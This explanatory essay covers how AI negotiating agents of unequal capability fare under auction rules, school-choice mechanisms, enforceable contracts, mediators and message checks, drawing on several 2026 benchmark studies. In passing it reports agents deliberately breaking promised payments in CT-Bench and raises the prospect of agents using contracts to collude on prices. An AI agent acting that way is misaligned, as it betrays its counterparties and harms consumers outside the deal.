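The result on selection applies here if owners copy the agents that earn them the most. Agents that leave their partners a generous share would then become less common unless greedy ones were penalized. Other agents can penalize them by refusing to deal, as they often did with the ruthless negotiator in the MIT competition.

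The weaker side is less likely to end up worse off than before the two sides met. A shopper whose agent cannot agree on a price usually keeps her money, so her disagreement point (what she has if there is no deal) is the same as her starting point, and only a mistake can leave her worse off. The disagreement point falls below the starting point when strong agents harm the weaker side without dealing with it, for example by driving up the price of computing power or taking its customers.

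The result on alignment applies only to agents with goals of their own. If agents merely follow instructions, what matters is how much their owners care about the people on the other side.

Mohseni also assumes that the stronger party becomes steadily more independent of the weaker one. Between AI agents, copying can reverse this trend within months, and an owner can replace a weak agent in a day. Humans as a population cannot upgrade themselves like that. But replacing an agent helps only if someone sells a better one that the owner can afford.

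## Rules that protect weaker agents and keep cooperation going

An owner who can't get a better agent may still get a better deal if the rules of the interaction change. Some rules limit how much an agent can gain through greater skill, while others make promises enforceable or block bad deals.

### Auctions in which honesty is the best strategy

In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so bidding well takes skill. Suppose three agents value an object at $90, $65 and $40, and each knows only that the others' values could be anything from $0 to $100. In equilibrium, each bids two-thirds of its value. The first agent wins at $60 and gains $30. If it correctly predicted a next-highest bid of about $43, it could win with $44 and gain $46. If it naively bid its full $90, it would gain nothing.

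In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three agents bid their true values, the first pays $65 and gains $25. The agent no longer gains from predicting the other bids, because its own bid doesn't set the price. Bidding $70 would give the same result, and bidding $60 would lose the object. Bidding $100 would matter only if a rival bid between $90 and $100, and the agent would then pay more than the object is worth to it.

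A rule is strategy-proof if honesty is at least as good as any other strategy, whatever the others do. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) shows this for the second-price auction one step at a time. Let v be the bidder's value, b its bid and p the highest rival bid, all in whole dollars, and suppose the bidder loses ties. Then

payoff from bidding b + 1 − payoff from bidding b = v − b if p = b, and 0 otherwise

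Each step up towards v can therefore only help, and no step beyond v can help.

Weaker AI agents often fail to see that bidding their full value is the best strategy in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four older or smaller models in these auctions, with values from $0 to $49. All four bid too low on average, by between $0.50 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and $5.30 (Gemma 3 27B). Their most common plan was to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid.

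Such mistakes cause fairly small losses under this rule. Against two honest rivals, an agent that always bid $5.30 too low would lose about 6% of its expected gain, and one that always bid $10 too low would lose about 19%.

Presenting the auction more clearly reduced the errors. When the price rose step by step and agents only had to choose whether to stay in, Gemma's average error fell from $5.30 to $0.30. In sealed bidding, a short explanation that an agent's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays cut the average size of the four models' errors from $3.20 to $1.95. Prompting the models to think about their opponents' bids made the errors larger.

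Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were wrong by three cents on average. But when the researchers reworded the same rule to describe the payment as a "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70, while GPT-5 was unaffected. Claude often worked out the correct bid for a different kind of auction, in which winners pay their own bids. Even a capable agent can lose the protection of a strategy-proof rule if it mistakes that rule for another.

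### School places in Boston

Until 2005, Boston's public schools assigned places by a rule that rewarded families for ranking schools strategically. Each school first admitted students who had ranked it first, then filled any remaining places with students who had ranked it second, and so on. A student who missed out on a popular first choice could find that the second choice was already full. A parents' group with about 180 members taught families how to avoid this, for example by ranking a less popular school first. Nearly 20% of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their top choices, and 27% of those students got no school on their list.

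*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) models school choice among sincere families, who rank schools honestly, and sophisticated families, who choose the best ranking given what others do. In an example adapted from the paper, schools A, B and C have one place each. Ann and Ben are sophisticated and both like B best. Carl is sincere and prefers A, then B, then C. He has the highest priority at B, but Ann has priority over him at A.

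Ann expects to lose B to Ben, so she ranks A first and gets it. Ben ranks B first and gets it. When the authority turns to Carl's second choice, B is full, so he ends up at C even though he had the strongest claim to B.

Boston replaced this rule with a strategy-proof one called deferred acceptance, in which schools accept students only provisionally. A rejected student applies to the next school on their list and can displace anyone there with lower priority. Carl is still rejected by A, but he now takes B from Ben. Ben goes to C, his second choice, and Ann still gets A.

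Pathak and Sönmez proved that under the old rule, sincere students in effect lose their priority to sophisticated ones at every school except their first choice. Sophisticated students do at least as well under the old rule as under the new one, if they reach the equilibrium that is best for them. When a sincere student becomes sophisticated, the other sophisticated students gain nothing and may lose. This may explain why the leader of the parents' group opposed the change.

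The new rule doesn't help every sincere student, since some gained under the old rule at the expense of other sincere students. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) found that in large school systems where many students share the same priority, many students, sincere or not, could prefer either rule. Some groups could benefit from being sincere if others knew that they were, much as Schelling's bargainers could gain from a visible weakness.

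AI agents also rank schools more honestly in deferred acceptance when they are told why honesty is safe. The four older models in the auction experiment put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. A short note explaining that a rejection only sends the student on to the next choice cut this to 0.2%.

### What strategy-proof rules leave unequal

A strategy-proof rule removes the reward for outguessing others, but an agent still needs to know what an outcome is worth to its owner. If it values an object at $90 when its owner would get only $50 of use from it, an honest bid can lose money. The rule also doesn't equalise outside options. If an object is really worth $90 to an agent's owner and the agent finds an identical one elsewhere for $50, it gains $40, compared with $25 in the auction above. An agent that is better at searching can therefore still gain more.

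Bargaining between one buyer and one seller is harder to fix, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out a perfect procedure when both values are private. A price fixed in advance removes the reward for haggling, because each side can only accept or refuse, but it also blocks some deals that would benefit both sides. If both values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, a fixed price of $50 captures 75% of the possible gains. The earlier procedure, in which both sides name a price and trade at the average, captures 84% but rewards skill. Protecting the weaker side with a fixed price therefore gives up about nine percentage points of the possible gains.

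### Contracts that the agents cannot break

Weak agents may also lose because nobody can make their partners keep promises. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether contracts help. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two agents cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares and use up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and an agent that doesn't scores nothing.

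On 40 of the 80 boards, one agent can reach the goal alone but the other needs its help. On 20 boards, both need help, and on the other 20, neither does. Agents can promise to pay for each other's moves, but without a contract they can break these promises. Across six models, agents failed to deliver 32% of the promised payments, either deliberately or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

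The researchers tried three kinds of contract, which the agents negotiated before the first move. In the first, the agents agreed who would pay for which squares, a program made the payments automatically, and an agent without enough chips to pay scored zero. In the second, the agreement stayed in ordinary language and an AI judge decided whether it covered each move. The third transferred points between the agents when one of them reached the goal.

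Payment contracts enforced by a program raised the agents' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where both agents needed help, both finished 79% of the time with these contracts and 61% of the time with no contract. With contracts written in ordinary language, both finished only 46% of the time. Agents with ordinary-language contracts made fewer further trades, often because they wrongly thought the contract already covered what they needed.

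On the unequal boards, program-enforced payment contracts raised the total score. The weaker side's score rose by 68%, while the stronger side's did not change significantly. This is surprising given bargaining theory. The stronger agent can score 70 alone, the weaker one nothing, and the two together up to 140, so if they could transfer points freely, Nash's solution would give the stronger agent 105 and the weaker one 35. Wyse and colleagues suggest that models on the stronger side may not have spotted ways to use their advantage. In 49% of the contracts on these boards, each side paid for the same number of squares.

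Contracts over points made it easier for stronger agents to use their advantage. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one side received any points from the other. Stronger agents that made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained 7.4 points on average from these contracts. Enforcement protects a weak agent from broken promises but not from bad terms, and a more capable opponent might get it to accept worse ones. CT-Bench couldn't test this, because both agents always used the same model and differed only in their positions on the board.

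Enforceable contracts could also solve Fearon's commitment problem, because an agent could bind itself before it became stronger. This works only if the enforcer can still penalize the agent for a breach after it has become stronger. A platform that holds a deposit from the agent could do so even if the capability gap grew, but only up to the value of the deposit.

### Mediators and mixed groups

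A neutral mediator can make cooperation safe without a contract. Suppose each agent in a prisoner's dilemma can let a mediator choose for it. The mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate for both agents if both use it, but will cheat for the agent that uses it if only one does. Using the mediator is then never worse for an agent than cheating on its own, and it is better if the other agent also uses the mediator.

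*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other ways of supporting cooperation. Six models of unequal strength played four games, in every possible pairing or group. Each agent could gain by cheating, and the models could propose mediators or contracts and vote on them. The table shows average payoffs for four of the models, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone cheats and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

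| Rule | All six models | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no support | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Changing partners, with a record of past actions | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

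GPT-4o, the weakest model overall, did better under every form of support than without any. But its gap with Gemini was about 0.6 with a mediator or contracts, the rules that raised the total most, compared with 0.2 without support and 0.1 in repeated play. Gemini could score above 1 with contracts because other agents paid it to cooperate. Capability was not the only influence on scores, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Qwen3-30B with contracts because it was sometimes too generous.

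A mediator protects an agent against cheating only if the agent uses it. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't, even when a good plan was available. GPT-4o sometimes identified handing over its decision as the best choice but chose at random to remain unpredictable. A platform could make the mediator the default, which would help as the capability gap grew. The platform would also have to keep the mediator independent, because a strong agent could otherwise influence the plan in its own favour.

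### Checking messages and blocking losses

Common standards already let AI agents from different companies communicate. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how agents find one another and delegate tasks, while Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Neither ensures that a negotiation is fair or efficient. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes adding negotiation rules to A2A messages and checking each message before it reaches the other side. For example, the checker would block an offer made after the deadline and flag an offer that was worse for the sender than its previous one.

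They tested this on two small Llama models, each bargaining with a copy of itself over 100 units each of two goods. Each side valued a different good twice as highly as the other good, so an even split of both achieved only 75% of the maximum value. The results for completed deals were:

| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 76% | 78% |
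| Llama 4 Scout | 76% | 84% | 83% |

Checking added little to the value of the deals. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that checking made results more consistent for both models. The evidence for this is good for the smaller model, whose standard deviation fell from 15 to 8 percentage points. For the larger model it fell only from 6.6 to 5.8, which could easily be chance in 30 trials.

The proposal could stop an agent from breaking the procedure, for example by looking at sealed bids, but only if the platform or both sides enforced it. It can't detect manipulation in messages that follow the rules, so it would probably do little against an opponent whose main advantage is persuasion, and less as that advantage grew. Albayaydh and Zhao also didn't test two different models against each other.

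A simpler check is whether a deal would lose money. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) calls an agent individually rational if it never accepts a price that leaves it worse off than no deal. The prompt in *TERMS-Bench* states this as a hard rule, but an instruction alone isn't reliable. Some weak models in Liang and Xu's experiments accepted loss-making contracts despite being told not to. It would be safer to have an ordinary program compare the price with the owner's limit before the agent can accept.

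The owner can install such a check without anyone else's consent, and it works however capable the opponent is, as long as the agent can't change the limit. It prevents losses caused by mistakes but does not protect the agent's share of the gains. If the bike's owner sets a minimum of $30, the check blocks a sale at $25 but allows one at $31, which leaves him $1 of the $50 surplus. The owner also has to know what the item is worth. For a contract with many terms and uncertain demand, working that out may be as hard as the negotiation.

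### Disclosure and a common agent

People with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, so a marketplace could tell owners which model represents each side. Knowing this could prompt an owner to switch agents, set a stricter limit or refuse to haggle, though disclosure itself doesn't remove any of a strong agent's advantages. Nobody appears to have tested whether disclosure improves results for owners of weaker agents.

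A model's name may not be enough to predict how an agent will negotiate. In Albayaydh and Zhao's auctions, Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value in all 30 trials and Llama 3.1 8B in only one. Both always produced the efficient outcome, so someone who checked only the outcomes would have missed the difference. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that replacing an agent's model without retesting the agent could change how it negotiates without anyone noticing. A marketplace would therefore need to verify which model was running and publish test results for it.

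Disclosure could also help strong agents find weak ones to exploit, and this risk grows with the capability gap. Telling only the owner would reduce the risk, though a capable opponent might still recognise a weak agent from its messages.

Giving both sides the same agent removes the capability gap. Anthropic did this in the market where all the employees used Opus. But CT-Bench shows that two copies of one model can still get very different results if one has a better outside option. Some models also bargain much better as buyers than as sellers, as Qwen3-Max did, so the choice of shared agent can favour one side.

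A marketplace that gives everyone the same agent would have to stop people from bringing better ones or giving the shared agent more time to reason. As better agents became available, users would have more reason to break that rule or trade elsewhere. The marketplace could reduce this incentive by upgrading everyone's agent at once.

### The case against intervening

Stronger agents often find better deals, as the flagship models did in Liang and Xu's negotiations, and both sides can benefit if delay doesn't cancel out the advantage. A rule that kept strong agents out or made both sides use the same weaker agent would give up some of these gains.

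Rules that equalise outcomes can also discourage owners from improving their agents. In an invented example, two equal agents split a surplus of $50 evenly. One owner can pay $3 for a better agent, which raises the surplus to $54 and takes 70% of it. That owner's share would rise from $25 to $37.80, and the other side's would fall to $16.20. If a rule required an equal split, each side would get $27. The owner would gain only $2 from the upgrade and wouldn't buy it, even though it would raise the surplus by $4, which is $1 more than it costs.

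Without the rule, however, the owner would pay up to $12.80 for an improvement worth only $4 to the two sides combined. Most of that spending would buy a larger share of the same surplus. Strategy-proof rules discourage such spending while still rewarding agents that judge values more accurately or find better alternatives. The objection is therefore stronger against rules that fix prices or shares than against second-price auctions or deferred acceptance.

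Competition between agents may also increase cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues simulated owners gradually switching to the models that earned the most. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, cooperation rose to 90–100%, partly because owners abandoned the weaker models. Without any of these, the switching made cooperation even rarer. The result favours rules that make cooperation profitable over rules that protect weak agents, but the simulation assumes that every owner can afford to switch.

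Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the deal. Two sellers' agents could use an enforceable contract to keep prices high, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support such collusion. Whoever enforces agents' contracts would need to refuse those that harm outsiders in this way.

Strong agents may avoid marketplaces whose rules take away their advantage. Boston could impose its new rule on every family that wanted a place in a public school, but owners of AI agents can often choose where to trade. So a marketplace that protects weak agents must offer strong ones something in return, such as more trading partners or promises they can rely on.
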